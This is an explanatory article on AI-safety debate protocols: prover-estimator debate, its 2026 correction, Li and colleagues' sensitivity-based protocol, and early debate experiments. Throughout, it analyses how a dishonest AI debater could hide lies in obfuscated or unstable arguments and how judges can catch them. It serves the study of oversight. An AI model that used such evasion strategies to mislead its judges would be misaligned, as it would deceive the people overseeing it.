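An obfuscated argument wins because the honest debater has to point to a flaw that it cannot find. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem only when a debater can write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator protocol in June 2025 for longer arguments, and it changes which side has to find an error. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

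An estimator that detects a flaw but cannot locate it can spread its doubt over all the sub-claims. If the prover cannot locate the flaw either, it cannot show that this doubt is misplaced.

The main theorem of the 2025 version contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in a July 2026 revision, which changed the definition of stability and most of the figures, and dropped one result.

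### How a debate runs

Suppose the prover claims that caffeine improves students' exam results. The debate has these steps:

1. The estimator states the probability that the claim is true, for example 20%.
2. The prover says whether this figure is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule, the aggregator, turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim. Here the prover names three trials, and the aggregator is "most true", so the claim holds if at least two of the trials found an improvement.
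4. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim.
5. The protocol compares these new probabilities with the 20% from step 1, and rewards or penalises the prover.
6. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, a person answers the last question, and the protocol compares the answer with the estimator's probability.

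For the comparison in step 5, the protocol draws a random "yes" or "no" for each sub-claim, using the estimator's probabilities, and applies the aggregator to these answers to get a result of 1 or 0. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result minus the estimator's earlier figure, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it said "too high", it receives the negative of that amount, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing. The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's.

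So a prover that says "too low" gains, on average, if the estimator's new probabilities imply a higher probability for the claim than its earlier one. Until the last step, the protocol checks the estimator's probabilities only against each other.

Before the first round, the protocol also draws an answer to the main question from the estimator's first probability, and gives the prover a very small reward if that answer matches the prover's own. At the end, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the details the person needs, so the prover can't adapt them to the course of the argument.

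In the following example, caffeine does help, all three trials found an improvement, and the prover is honest. The estimator is dishonest and keeps its probabilities low. For each trial, the prover cites three sources, such as the published results table, and the aggregator is again "most true". The implied figures assume the estimator treats the sub-claims as independent.

| Claim in dispute | Stake | Estimator's probability | Figure for comparison | Prover's average reward |
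|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the trials found an improvement | 1/6,400 | 20% | 21.6% (from 30% for each trial) | +0.0000025 |
| The first trial found an improvement | 1/80 | 30% | 10.4% (from 20% for each source) | −0.00245 |
| The results table shows an improvement | 1 | 20% | 100% (a person's answer) | +0.8 |

The prover loses the second round although it is right, because the estimator defends a wrong probability with even less accurate ones. But a person then judges a true claim to which the estimator has assigned a probability of only 20%. The estimator could instead have given each source the correct probability, 100%, one round earlier. The prover would then have gained 0.7/80, or about 0.009, which is still more than 50 times what it could have lost in the first round.

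### Why later rounds have larger stakes

An honest prover always picks the sub-claim whose estimated probability is furthest from the truth, so a large error stays in the debate until the estimator or a person corrects it. The correction must then earn the prover more than its total losses so far, so the stakes must grow from round to round.

Growing stakes are not enough if the estimator can spread a large error across many sub-claims while keeping its probabilities consistent. Suppose a claim has 100 sub-claims, each of which is in fact true, and the aggregator is "all true", meaning the claim is true only if every sub-claim is. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 37% and each sub-claim 99%. These probabilities are consistent, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The estimator is off by 63 percentage points on the claim but by only one point on any sub-claim the prover can pick. This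 would not work if the aggregator were "most true", because 99% for each sub-claim would then imply almost 100% for the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore require stability, which means that small errors about the sub-claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. In the 2025 version, for ε between 0 and ½ and ρ between 0 and 1, a split is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every sub-claim's probability by less than ε changes the claim's probability by less than ρε. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, errors of up to 10 points about the sub-claims may shift the conclusion by less than 5 points. If all three caffeine trials are true and the estimator treats them as independent and gives each 90%, "most true" shifts by 2.8 points, which meets the condition, while "all true" shifts by 27 points and fails it.

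The condition resembles the limit on K in doubly-efficient debate, but it applies to each split rather than to the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the condition natural for questions that call for judgment. For example, researchers who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the overall conclusion changes.

The stakes grow by a factor of 1/r in each round, where

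r = ε(1 − ρ)/4.

With ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, r is 1/80, so each stake is 80 times the one before. The 2025 proof focuses on the last round in which the estimator's probability for the disputed claim is wrong by more than ε. In that round, its probabilities for the sub-claims are all nearly right, since otherwise the prover would have picked a sub-claim with a large error and the error would have continued into the next round. By stability, these probabilities imply a figure for the claim within ρε of the truth. The prover therefore gains at least ε − ρε, or 5% of the stake. Its earlier losses total at most 1/80 + 1/6,400 + …, or about 1.3% of the same stake, so it finishes ahead. With equal stakes, it could have lost 20 times this gain in a single earlier round.

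The estimator can also be truthful from the start. An honest prover then says "about right" every time and receives only the initial reward. That reward has to be smaller than every later stake, and with two levels of splitting, as in the caffeine debate, it is 1/512,000.

### An obfuscated argument under the new rules

In the earlier example, a debater calls a large composite number prime and claims that none of ten intervals contains a factor. That debater is now the prover. Suppose exactly one interval contains a factor, and neither debater knows which.

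The estimator can run a fast primality test, so it gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0%. The prover gets no initial reward. The estimator then gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor, which is consistent with 0% for the claim as long as it predicts that exactly one of the ten contains a factor. The prover picks an interval and divides it into ten again. The estimator gives each smaller interval 99%, and at the third level 99.9%.

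If a person can check the interval at that point, the prover's best guess is that 99.9% is too low. If it says so, it gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so its average reward is zero. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, which leaves the average at zero. Under the older rules, the same prover won 999 debates out of 1,000.

The same calculation shows that an honest prover can also gain very little. Suppose the number is prime, and an honest prover defends it with the same intervals against a dishonest estimator that gives the same probabilities. The prover says "too low" and is right every time, but it gains only 0.001 at the end of each debate. After ten levels it would gain 10⁻¹⁰. Because "all true" is not a stable aggregator for many sub-claims, an honest prover that argues this way does hardly better than a dishonest one, and it needs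 a different argument for the same answer.

### Probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the truth

The intervals are an easy case because the prover knows nothing about where the factor is. A prover with partial knowledge, for instance that factors are more common in some kinds of interval, could use it to predict the estimator's errors. The general proof has to show that the estimator can always take such knowledge into account.

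It does so with a notion called indistinguishability. Any test that the prover could carry out on a set of answers to the sub-claims can be applied both to the true answers and to answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. If the average results differ by less than a small number δ for every such test, the prover cannot distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Its statements that a probability is too low or too high are then about as accurate as random guesses, and each round earns it no more than about δ.

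Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) build such probabilities by repeated correction. They start by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If the prover has a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the true answers, they shift the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. For example, if the prover tends to pick sub-claims that are false more often than the estimator says, the correction lowers their probabilities. The method is a form of online gradient descent, a standard technique for learning from a series of errors. Known results about this technique limit how many corrections are possible before the prover has no test that can distinguish the probabilities from the true answers.

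Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires the true answers. The construction proves that an estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find that estimator, or one as good, from the rewards alone.

In the proof, the estimator can also use the prover's own strategy at every step of its calculation, which formalizes the assumption that both debaters have the same knowledge. In the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving suggested that the estimator should be able to read the prover's reasoning or its context, to make that assumption hold in practice.

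### What the theorems promise

The 2025 version states two main bounds, where n is the length of the question in bits:

- **Completeness.** Suppose the claim has a stable decomposition, and one prover can answer all the sub-claims in it correctly. That prover then earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness.** For every prover there is an estimator of limited size that holds the prover's average reward to at most P/n + η. P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is a small number that the designer can choose.

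The requirement that the prover can answer every sub-claim is important. Irving pointed out that without it, one could rewrite a problem as polynomials, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE, and obtain any amount of independent evidence about values that neither debater can compute.

Together, the two bounds favor an honest prover. With ε = 0.1, a prover that answers 70% of questions correctly earns at most about 0.7/n against a good estimator, while an honest prover earns at least 0.9/n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) state that in every equilibrium the prover answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, which is only 60% for ε = 0.1. A guarantee of 99% requires ε = 0.0025, and with ρ = ½ the stakes must then grow 3,200-fold in each round.

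Soundness does not depend on stability, because a false answer that rests on an unstable argument also earns the prover nothing. A developer who is unsure whether stable arguments exist therefore risks losing correct answers, but not rewarding false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) add that a developer could tell from the prover's average reward whether training has worked, because the reward stays below a known level if the models can't find stable arguments they can defend.

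These guarantees are weaker in two ways than those for doubly-efficient debate. They hold on average over a collection of questions, and the result of a single debate is only loosely related to who was right. The theorem allows a prover that is correct on 99% of questions to answer the remaining 1% dishonestly, even if those are the questions that matter most.

The equilibrium is also only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to its strategy first. Training therefore has to keep the estimator close to its best reply, for example by updating it several times for each prover update. When Guan and Hou tried this with small models, they made five estimator updates for every prover update.

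### The correction of 2026

In the 2025 version, the estimator gave each sub-claim a probability conditional on the answers the protocol had already drawn for the earlier ones. In the ten-interval example, this lets a lying prover gain from an obfuscated argument. The estimator knows that exactly one interval contains a factor. In one debate out of ten, the random draw gives "no factor" for each of the first nine, so the estimator has to give "no factor" a probability of 0% for the tenth. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, but it can pick the tenth interval, say that 0% is too low, and be right nine times out of ten.

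The revision defines stability by marginal probabilities, which do not depend on what the protocol has drawn for the other sub-claims. The estimator's probability for the tenth interval is then 90%, as it is for every other interval, so the prover has nothing to exploit.

Marginal probabilities make stability harder to achieve, because errors about different sub-claims may be linked. In the caffeine example, a dishonest estimator could give each pair of trials a 5% chance of being wrong together. There are three pairs and each trial belongs to two of them, so every trial has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority then has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.8% if each trial had the same 10% chance of error but the errors were independent.

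In the revision, ρ instead means the factor by which an error can grow between the sub-claims and the claim. This factor is 1.5 for three trials that all support the conclusion. It can't be below 1 for any aggregator whose result depends on the sub-claims, because in the worst case all the errors occur together. Li and colleagues show that ρ equals a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity.

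The stakes now grow by a factor of ρ per round, and an honest prover receives a reward of about 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. For ρ = 1.5 and ten levels, this reward is about 1/86. With the 80-fold growth of the 2025 version, it would be less than 1 part in 10²⁰. The guaranteed share of correct answers falls slightly, from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε.

### The cost of the estimator

The protocol takes less work than searching the whole argument. Suppose a full argument that a person could check has n^c steps, for some constant c. If the critic in an ordinary recursive debate chose sub-claims at random, catching a single flaw would take about n^c debates. The 2025 version needs about n debates to give a useful training signal, and a person answers one question in each.

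The estimator's own work is a larger cost. According to the 2025 bound, it may need on the order of

q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²

steps, each of which can call on the prover's strategy. Here q is the number of sub-claims in each split and d is the number of levels. A liar's extra reward η has to be small compared with the honest reward of 1/n, so η must be of order ε/n. The estimator's size then grows roughly as n³. For an argument of n² steps, checking everything would take less work than running the estimator. The protocol saves work only if c is above 3, and for c = 4 it saves a factor of about n.

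This comparison assumes q is constant, but q appears in an exponent because the estimator needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. In the 2025 theorem, q is of order c(8/ε)^c. With ε = 0.1 and c = 4, (8/ε)^c alone is about 41 million, so 2^(2q) has more than 20 million digits. With these values, the estimator would do less work than a full check only for questions too long to write down.

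The revision replaces 2^(2q) with 2^(3q), which is about 10²⁷ for 30 sub-claims. These figures are upper limits, and a trained model might give good enough probabilities with far less work. But the theorem doesn't show that it would, so the proven saving is only in how the work grows with n when q is fixed.

### Independent evidence as a route to stability

Many arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed making them stable by replacing single facts with majority votes, an idea John von Neumann used in 1956 to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If a step depends on a single trial, the prover instead cites many trials and uses the result that most of them show.

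The votes must be independent. Formally, every question in the argument that a person would have to answer needs s other questions that each point to the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), even when the answers to the rest are known. For ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, each of these s questions may point to the wrong answer at most once in 40,000 cases. Weaker evidence, right only two times out of three, is also acceptable if there is more of it.

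Every level of the argument has its own votes, so the amount of evidence needed multiplies with each level. If each vote needs 30 pieces of evidence, an argument with three levels needs 27,000 for every original question.

Asking people the questions one at a time cannot confirm that their errors are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum note on the 2025 version, gives an example in which 1,001 trials all rely on the same data set, which has a 1% chance of being faulty. Each trial has a 1% chance of being wrong, so checking any one of them reveals nothing unusual. If the errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. Because the trials share a data set, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many trials the prover adds. Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.01, no number of votes can reduce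 random variation more than 100 independent votes would.

The method also makes safety depend on the evidence being independent. If an argument is unstable, the honest prover only loses its reward, but if a judge accepts a majority vote over evidence that is not independent, the vote may give the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) recognised this and left open how a judge could establish independence, perhaps through a further debate about where the evidence comes from. The 2026 revision no longer contains the theorem. Under its definition, which allows for errors that occur together, no amount of voting can bring ρ below 1.

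### What the protocol changes about obfuscation

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for debate. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, and thought the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020.

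The disagreement is about which half of the problem matters, soundness or completeness. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on how debate could support a safety case, asked whether people who knew about obfuscation should change their minds, now that it was a problem only for completeness. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem. The prover-estimator protocol gives a much better reason to expect that lying won't win, but an honest prover still needs a stable argument, which the honest debaters in the 2020 physics trials often lacked.

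Barnes also considered the 2025 definition of stability very strict. It requires the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its sub-claims, which rules out any argument where errors add up, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. The revised definition allows errors to grow, but the honest prover's reward shrinks by the same factor at each level. For a claim that needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, that factor is q, so the reward falls as quickly as the chance of finding a single flaw by random search.

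Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) also note that the protocol lacks the original debate game's exchange of argument and counterargument, and that it does not deal with systematic errors in human judgment or with information that a debater hides in its choice of sub-claims.

Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a proof in a textbook, and the judge, who cannot see it, has to decide whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the judge cannot settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater has to argue about which proof would be the natural one to include in a textbook, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence for that.

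## How sensitive an argument may be to a single error

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover's reward shrinks at every level by a factor ρ, which measures how much small errors can grow as they pass up the argument. Li and colleagues designed a protocol that uses the same number to decide which part of an argument to check. The second debater, instead of estimating probabilities, either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to error or picks one sub-claim at random, where the debate continues.

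### The rules

Li and colleagues' example is an AI system that has carried out a study in the social sciences. The study relies on a statistical assumption, and debater A claims that the assumption is reasonable because most papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers. Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator (here "most true"), a number of levels and a limit on ρ, for example 4. Each level has three steps:

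1. A splits its claim into sub-claims and answers "yes" or "no" to each. Here, each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. If the aggregator turns these answers into a different conclusion from the one A is defending, A loses at once.
2. B calculates ρ from the aggregator and A's answers. If ρ is above the limit, A loses.
3. Otherwise, B draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. A now has to defend its answer to that sub-claim.

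After the last level, a person answers the remaining question, and A wins if the person agrees with A.

The aggregator also has to suit the claim, since counting papers can't help answer a question that papers can't settle. Li and colleagues require splits that a person can easily confirm are valid, and a debater loses if it proposes a split that doesn't meet this standard.

### Fractional block sensitivity

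If A's conclusion is false, some of its answers must be false too, but A can choose which. Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how thinly A can spread these errors across its answers. Suppose A defends a false conclusion in many debates and varies which answers it lies about. If the best A can do is keep each answer false in at most a quarter of the debates, then ρ is 4. With a higher ρ, each answer can be false less often, so a lie is harder to find.

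The formal definition starts from sensitive sets. A set of answers is sensitive if changing all of them reverses the conclusion. Each sensitive set S gets a weight w_S of at least 0, and for any one answer, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest possible total weight:

ρ = max Σ w_S, where Σ w_S over the sets S containing i is at most 1, for every answer i.

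*On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines ordinary block sensitivity as the largest number of sensitive sets that can be chosen without any two overlapping. The total equals this number if every weight must be 0 or 1. The fractional version also allows weights in between.

This kind of problem, where the total and all the limits are weighted sums, is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual puts weights t_i of at least 0 on the answers instead of the sets:

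ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i over the answers i in S is at least 1, for every sensitive set S.

The first program finds A's best way to hide errors, and the dual finds B's best way to search for them. B draws answer i with probability t_i/ρ. If A's conclusion is false, then A's false answers form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. The weights t_i in that set add up to at least 1, so B draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if B does not know which answers are false.

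Complexity theorists studied this quantity long before anyone applied it to debate. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced it, up to a constant factor, as "randomized certificate complexity". It is closely related to the number of places a randomised checker must read in a proof that may be wrong.

### Ninety-nine papers

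Suppose A says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption and 33 do not. Fifty papers make a majority, so the conclusion is false only if at least 17 of the 66 "yes" answers are false. B gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, as the dual requires, and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.

B picks one of the 66 papers at random. If the conclusion is false, B has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false answer. B cannot do better, because A could lie about every possible group of 17 papers equally often, and then A's answer about any given paper would be false in only 17 of every 66 debates. B ignores the other 33 papers because correcting a wrong "no" would only strengthen A's case. The ordinary block sensitivity here is 3, since only three groups of 17 fit into 66 without overlapping.

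The table shows how ρ changes with the aggregator and A's answers. The last column gives B's minimum chance of drawing a false answer when the conclusion is false.

| Aggregator | A's answers | False answers needed | ρ | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most true | 99 yes | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Most true | 66 yes, 33 no | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most true | 55 yes, 44 no | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| Most true | 50 yes, 49 no | 1 | 50 | 2% |
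| All true | 99 yes | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| All true | 98 yes, 1 no | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With a limit of 4, a debater that claims 50 papers out of 99 loses before anyone checks a paper, even if the count is right. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural when answers depend on human judgment, because a conclusion that one misjudged paper could overturn deserves little confidence.

The same limit stops the obfuscated argument about prime numbers. A debater might argue that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor. This argument needs all ten sub-claims to be true, so ρ is 10 and the debater loses at once, without B having to find the factor.

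In the last row, A argues that a claim is *false* and names one false sub-claim as the reason, so B knows exactly which answer to check. The aggregator "all true" is therefore as fragile as possible for a debater defending the claim, but completely robust for one attacking it.

### Uneven weights

B often has to check some answers more than others. Suppose the assumption is reasonable only if most papers support it *and* the study's data are of the kind the papers discuss. One false answer about the data overturns the conclusion, but it takes 17 false answers about the papers to do the same. B gives the question about the data a weight of 1 and the question about each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ = 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9.

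B now asks about the data 20% of the time and about each paper 1.2% of the time. Wherever A has lied, B has at least a 20% chance of finding a false answer. If B drew all 100 questions equally often, it would catch a lie about the data only 1% of the time.

This flexibility is an advantage over the spot checks on a single model that Chen and colleagues propose, which treat all answers alike. Their protocols require a robust computation, and in this example one wrong answer in 100 is enough to change the result. Li and colleagues show that their condition on ρ covers the robust computations of Chen and colleagues as the special case of equal weights. They don't claim that their protocol is better in every respect, because Chen and colleagues start from a complete description of the computation, while A can work out each split during the debate.

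### Catching a lie several levels down

In a debate with d levels, A loses with probability at least ρ^(−d) if its original claim is false, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity. At each level, A loses immediately if its answers don't support its claim or its argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, its false answers form a sensitive set, and B draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. A then has to defend that false answer at the next level. With probability at least (1/ρ)^d, this happens d times in a row, and a person sees the last false answer and rejects it. The 1/ρ bound holds at every level however A splits its claim, so A gains nothing by adapting to B's earlier draws.

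With a limit of 4 and three levels, a false claim has a 1 in 64 chance of losing a single debate. That is low, but the debaters can repeat the debate. An honest A that answers everything correctly never loses, so one loss is enough to reject a claim. After 293 debates, a false claim has a 99% chance of having lost at least once.

If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom, and people answer only 293 of them. A gives 297 answers per run, or at most 87,021 over all 293 runs, which is less than a tenth of the number of bottom questions. Each additional level multiplies the number of bottom questions by 99 but the number of runs by only about 4.

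Developers can set a higher limit to admit more sensitive arguments, but they then need more runs. With a limit of 10, three levels require 4,603 runs for the same 99% chance of detection.

If a claim is rejected after a single loss, one mistake by an honest A can be enough to reject it. The completeness theorem assumes that an honest A can correctly answer every sub-claim in its argument and that people always answer a given question in the same way. If an honest A were instead wrong about 1% of the questions that reach a person, it would lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. A developer could tolerate a few losses, but a liar might lose only 1.6% of its runs, and reliably distinguishing that rate from 1% would take thousands of runs. The protocol therefore allows for error in how it combines sub-claims, but not in A's answers to them.

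### Why halving gains nothing here

The halving protocol also fits this scheme. A stretch of a computation is correct if both of its halves are correct, so the aggregator is "all true" with two sub-claims, and ρ is 2 at every level. A computation of 1,024 steps takes ten levels, so ρ^d is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In general, ρ^d equals the number of steps in the computation.

For 1,024 steps, a 99% chance of detecting the error takes 4,714 runs, which is more work than checking every step once. One debate was enough in the original halving protocol because B could rerun the computation and see which half was false, whereas here B picks a half at random.

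Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that any answer with a checkable proof can be split in this way, down to single steps of the check. So a question needs more than a recursive decomposition, because random draws save work only if ρ is well below the number of sub-claims.

Developers could safely let B choose which sub-claim to challenge, because an honest A's answers are all true and it wins whatever B picks. A B that knows a sub-claim is false could then go straight to it. The random draw guarantees a minimum chance of success for a B that doesn't know where the flaw is.

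### A limit that applies to every protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument, as long as human judgment is a black box. They treat B and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of sub-claims and can communicate with A without limit. It can ask the human-judgment oracle m questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

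To see the idea of the proof, suppose there is a single level and the checker may look at one of the 66 papers. However it chooses, it will look into some group of 17 papers at most 26% of the time. If the false answers are in that group, the checker usually sees exactly what it would have seen if the conclusion were true. With m questions and d levels, where every split has sensitivity at least ρ, the checker notices the difference with probability at most m/ρ^d.

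The checker therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions to be right 99% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 63 questions. The protocol uses 293, less than five times as many. Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance optimal" because this comparison holds for each individual argument, not just for the hardest ones.

This lower bound is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where a person answers only one question, and with the finding of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) that a judge needs only about log n looks. Those results count only the judge's effort, while the lower bound counts the questions of B and the judge together. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human questions to one here too, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree, with its 970,299 final questions. Similarly,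 B could do most of the 293 checks itself by predicting what people would say, and ask a person only to confirm an answer that looks false.

The lower bound rests on three assumptions:

- The argument is fixed. A may know another argument for the same claim with a lower ρ, and checking that one would take fewer questions.
- All the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If they all came down to the same question, a single answer would settle the debate.
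- Nobody can learn about human judgment except by asking. The proof changes the answers to a few well-hidden questions and leaves all the others as they were.

The third assumption is the least realistic. People's answers to related questions are related, so someone who knows how reviewers judged 50 papers can often guess how they will judge the next one. Li and colleagues conclude that any protocol that goes beyond the ρ^d barrier must relax this assumption. They consider it implausible that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could help, since they would require someone to "read the code" behind human judgment. They also wonder whether a protocol could use B's ability to solve the same problems as A, which their own protocol ignores.

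### What improves on prover-estimator debate

Both protocols handle the same class of arguments, but the new one has stronger guarantees. Prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over many questions, whereas the new protocol catches a lie with probability at least ρ^(−d) on every question, including those where a dishonest debater has the most to gain from a wrong answer.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest A wins against any B. An honest B uses the same weights against every A, whereas a good estimator has to suit the prover it faces. The claim is weaker for B in a single run, because a B that knows the flaw's location would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. But over enough runs, random draws catch almost every lie, whatever A does.

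This difference matters for training. Guan and Hou blamed the failure of their small prover-estimator models on a mismatch between the equilibrium in the theory and what gradient-based training finds. In Li and colleagues' protocol, B's part may not need training, because an ordinary program can solve the linear program and draw the sub-claim. A still has to learn to be honest, and its training signal is weak because, with a limit of 4 and three levels, a lie may make A lose only one debate in 64.

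The new protocol also avoids the estimator's enormous calculations, but the linear program can become large too. It has a constraint for every sensitive set, and 99 sub-claims have about 10³⁰ subsets. The weights follow from symmetry for "most true" and "all true", so B hardly has to calculate anything, but they could be hard to find for a complicated aggregator with many sub-claims.

### Literature reviews, proofs and code

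Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect ρ to be small in empirical science and law, where people reach conclusions by weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence. For example, if two thirds of the studies in a large literature review find that a drug works, more than a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority.

That covers only the first level. To show that a particular paper is correct, A might have to defend 20 points about its data and methods, all of which must hold, so ρ is 20 at the second level. The chance of catching a lie in one run is the product of the chances at each level, 17/66 × 1/20, or about 1 in 78. It takes 356 runs to reach a 99% chance of catching it, still fewer than the 1,980 questions in the full tree. But the developer would have to raise the limit to 20, or A would have to find a more robust case for each paper, for example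 by citing several replications.

Unlike the majority votes in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, this protocol does not require independent evidence. In the earlier example, 1,001 trials all rely on one data set. A fault in that data makes every trial wrong, so B's first draw is a false sub-claim. Errors that occur together are easier to find by random draws than errors in a few scattered places. But the person who checks the trial still has to notice the fault.

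Proofs are at the other extreme, since a single wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. A proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000 if A presents them all at one level, and splitting it into several levels doesn't help, because the sensitivities multiply to the same number. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes commented that an argument can make up for a lack of stability by being compact, because what matters is how quickly exploring the tree gives evidence about which debater is dishonest. By this measure, a 50-step proof with a single false step is slightly easier to check than a three-level argument with ρ = 4, because B has a 1 in 50 chance of drawing the false step in the proof, compared with 1 in 64 in the three-level argument.

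For longer proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters should have to support mathematical sub-claims with computer-checked proofs, for example in Lean, and debate only the sub-claims that depend on human judgment. This would work if all important questions fell into one of these two classes or could be split into parts that did, which the researchers describe as an optimistic hope.

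Code is harder to classify. The claim that a program with 100 parts has no faults requires all 100 parts to work, so ρ is 100. The redundancy that Chen and colleagues suggest does not help here, because every part still has to work. Suppose A supports each part with three tests and counts it as working if most of them pass. Two false test results about the same part are enough to overturn the conclusion. The best weights are ½ for each of the 300 tests, so ρ rises from 100 to 150.

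A can get a much lower ρ by claiming less. "The program gives the right output on most of these 99 inputs" is a robust claim if the program passes on nearly all of them, but it would still be true if the program failed disastrously on one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) say a prover should supply something stronger, reliable test coverage, so that the tests together make it likely that the code is correct even if no single test is sufficient evidence. How low ρ can be for such an argument depends on how much the tests overlap and on whether a person accepts the rule that leads from the test results to the claim about the code.

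The opposite claim, that the code has a fault, is easy to defend for a debater that can point to one. If the debater names the faulty part, and then the faulty line within it, ρ is 1 at each level and a single debate is enough. The protocol therefore requires much more debate to show that code is good than to show that it is bad. An honest debater cannot name a faulty line in the giant function that is almost certainly full of bugs nobody can locate, so it needs a different kind of evidence, such as how often similar functions have failed.

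## Do more rounds make judges more accurate? The experiments

In most experiments that varied the number of rounds, judges gained little or no accuracy after the first round or two, although in theory each extra round lets the same judge settle harder questions. Almost all of these experiments used free-text debate, where no rule forces the dispute to narrow. The debaters were people or AI models that the researchers had not trained to win debates.

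The results also depend on what the judge can see. In hidden-passage experiments, only the debaters can read the text that contains the answer. In shared-information experiments, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is worse at working out the answer.

### Four or six pixels

"AI safety via debate", the 2018 paper that proposed the method, compared two rounds with three in a game about pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the picture. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. After four pixels (two rounds) or six (three rounds), the judge picked one of the two digits. A search algorithm chose the debaters' moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge, so their play was probably close to optimal.

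| | Four pixels (two rounds) | Six pixels (three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar need not commit to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The liar had nine attempts at each picture, one for each wrong digit, and won if any of them succeeded. A third round raised the honest debater's win rate by 3.7 percentage points when the liar had to name its digit first, and by 14.7 points when it didn't. But the judge's accuracy without a debate also rose by 11.2 points when it saw six random pixels instead of four, so the longer debate may have helped mainly by showing more of the picture. Making the liar name its digit first mattered more than the extra round, raising the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 points with four pixels.

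The same team built a website where people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal only one pixel. An honest debater might point to a spot and call it the cat's green eye. The liar would have to call it a blade of grass and explain why the area around it was not green. The argument could continue until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the honest debater would reveal. The team played informally and found it extremely hard to lie, but left formal tests to later work.

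### Stories that the judge could skim

The next experiments used written arguments and human judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave each side one turn. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, writers who had read the story argued for the right answer and for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters each, and attached up to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers, who could see the story, the quotations and the arguments, had 90 seconds to choose an answer.

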